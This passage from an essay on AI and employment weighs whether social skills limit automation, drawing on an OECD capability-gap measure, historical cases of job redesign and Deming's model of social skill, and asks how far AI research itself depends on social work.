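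Very few social tests have used a standard as high as the Institute's. The comparison with debate champions and professional canvassers, which the AI systems won, comes closest. The 50% figure for the social side is illustrative, and a well-informed person could defend a much higher or lower one on the available evidence.

### Matching AI ratings to occupations

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares the OECD's ratings of AI in nine domains, including social interaction, with what each occupation requires, and combines the shortfalls into a "capability gap". A small gap means current AI is close to what the job needs. The OECD intends the measure to help people assess how AI may affect work over the next five to ten years.

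InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* gives the gaps for some broad groups:

| Occupational group | Capability gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

The largest gap is in the group whose work is perhaps the most social, which fits the idea of a social bottleneck. But sales also depends on dealing with people, and its gap is less than half as large. Frey and Osborne drew a similar distinction in 2013 by putting telemarketers and cashiers at high risk of automation. Selling may be easier for AI than social work because much of it is brief and transactional, and models are already good at persuasion.

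An occupation's overall gap also doesn't show which capabilities account for it. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the large gaps are in jobs that rely on judgement, social interaction, interpretation or non-standard physical activity. Psychiatrists and firefighters are both among the most protected occupations, presumably for different reasons. Better social skills alone would narrow the gap for psychiatrists but make little difference for firefighters. Forecasting the effect of better social skills would therefore require a separate measure of each occupation's gap in social interaction.

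The measure also shares the weaknesses of the ratings. Because the ratings mix different types of AI systems, a small gap may combine a chatbot's language skills with an industrial robot's dexterity, though no single machine has both. That may be why production work, which is mostly physical, appears closer to automation than legal work, which is mostly reading, writing and talking. Where the measure relies on the published ratings, it will also miss any progress since November 2024.

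The OECD describes the result as potential exposure, not as a forecast of job losses, which will also depend on costs, regulation and what people will accept. For example, many people might object to an AI judge even if its rulings were excellent.

### Can employers remove the social part?

The case against a social bottleneck starts from the history of automation. Frey and Osborne point out that electric street lamps replaced lamplighters without anyone building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. At first, each electric lamp had its own switch, which made the job so easy that children could do it on their way to school. Later, substations controlled the lamps, and lamplighters were hardly needed. Someone who assessed which of the lamplighter's tasks a machine could perform would have concluded that the job was safe.

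Their earlier paper, *The Future of Employment*, has similar examples. Kiva Systems avoided the hard problem of robot navigation in warehouses by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. Builders can assemble parts of a house in a factory, where a robot doesn't have to adapt to the weather or an irregular site.

Work that relies on social skills can change in the same way. Travellers used to book hotels by phone with a receptionist, whose patience and charm mattered. Most now book on a website, which works without either, so developers could automate booking without building a machine that had those skills.

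Deming's explanation of why workers with social skill earn more also gives this argument some support. In his model, each worker is better at some tasks than others, so a team gains when its members trade tasks, and social skill makes trading easier. If one AI system can do all the tasks well, there is much less to trade, and the many meetings held only because several people share the work would disappear.

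However, historical case studies that Deming cites in the same paper found that when firms introduced computers, they moved skilled workers into flexible teams that solved problems together. Computers took over routine work, and the remaining work was more social than before. That could happen again if AI systems need people to supervise them, explain their results and take responsibility for them. It is less likely if the systems can replace whole teams.

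The lamplighter argument also depends on whether social contact is a means to the service or the service itself. A bank customer who wants a new card doesn't need a conversation, and most would be glad to avoid one. A widow who sees a bereavement counsellor has come for the conversation, so a redesign that removed it would leave no service. Teaching is somewhere in between, since pupils can learn algebra from software but may not open it unless a teacher they like expects them to. The argument is therefore strong for office work and much of sales, but weak for the community and social service jobs with the largest gap in the OECD's measure.

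### AI research as a special case

Another reply is that social skill is a bottleneck in much of the economy, but that AI research, the most important job, doesn't need it. If AI systems could do AI research, progress might speed up in every field, and the social shortfall might not last long. Much of this research is writing code, running experiments and analysing results. These are close to the tasks that METR measures, so its trend is more relevant to AI research than to mediation or nursing.

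The first calculation also applies to research. If only 5% of a researcher's hours were social and the rest of the work became 100 times faster, research would speed up about 17 times, though the 5% is a guess. Experiments also take time to run, which would limit the speed-up even if research involved no social work. Researchers have to agree on priorities, divide scarce computing power and persuade colleagues to drop bad ideas. But a team of mostly AI systems might avoid many of these conversations, so social skill is probably a weaker constraint on AI research than on most professional work.

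In the deep world, faster research might then close the social gap by itself. In the contingent world, someone would have to direct the research at social skill, and they would still lack a checkable reward. AI researchers could test a new method for training models to program as fast as their computers allow, but they might have to wait a year and ask a couple whether a model's advice had helped them stay together. Simulated people like those in *EIBench* would remove the wait, but only if a reply that calms a simulated customer also calms a real one.
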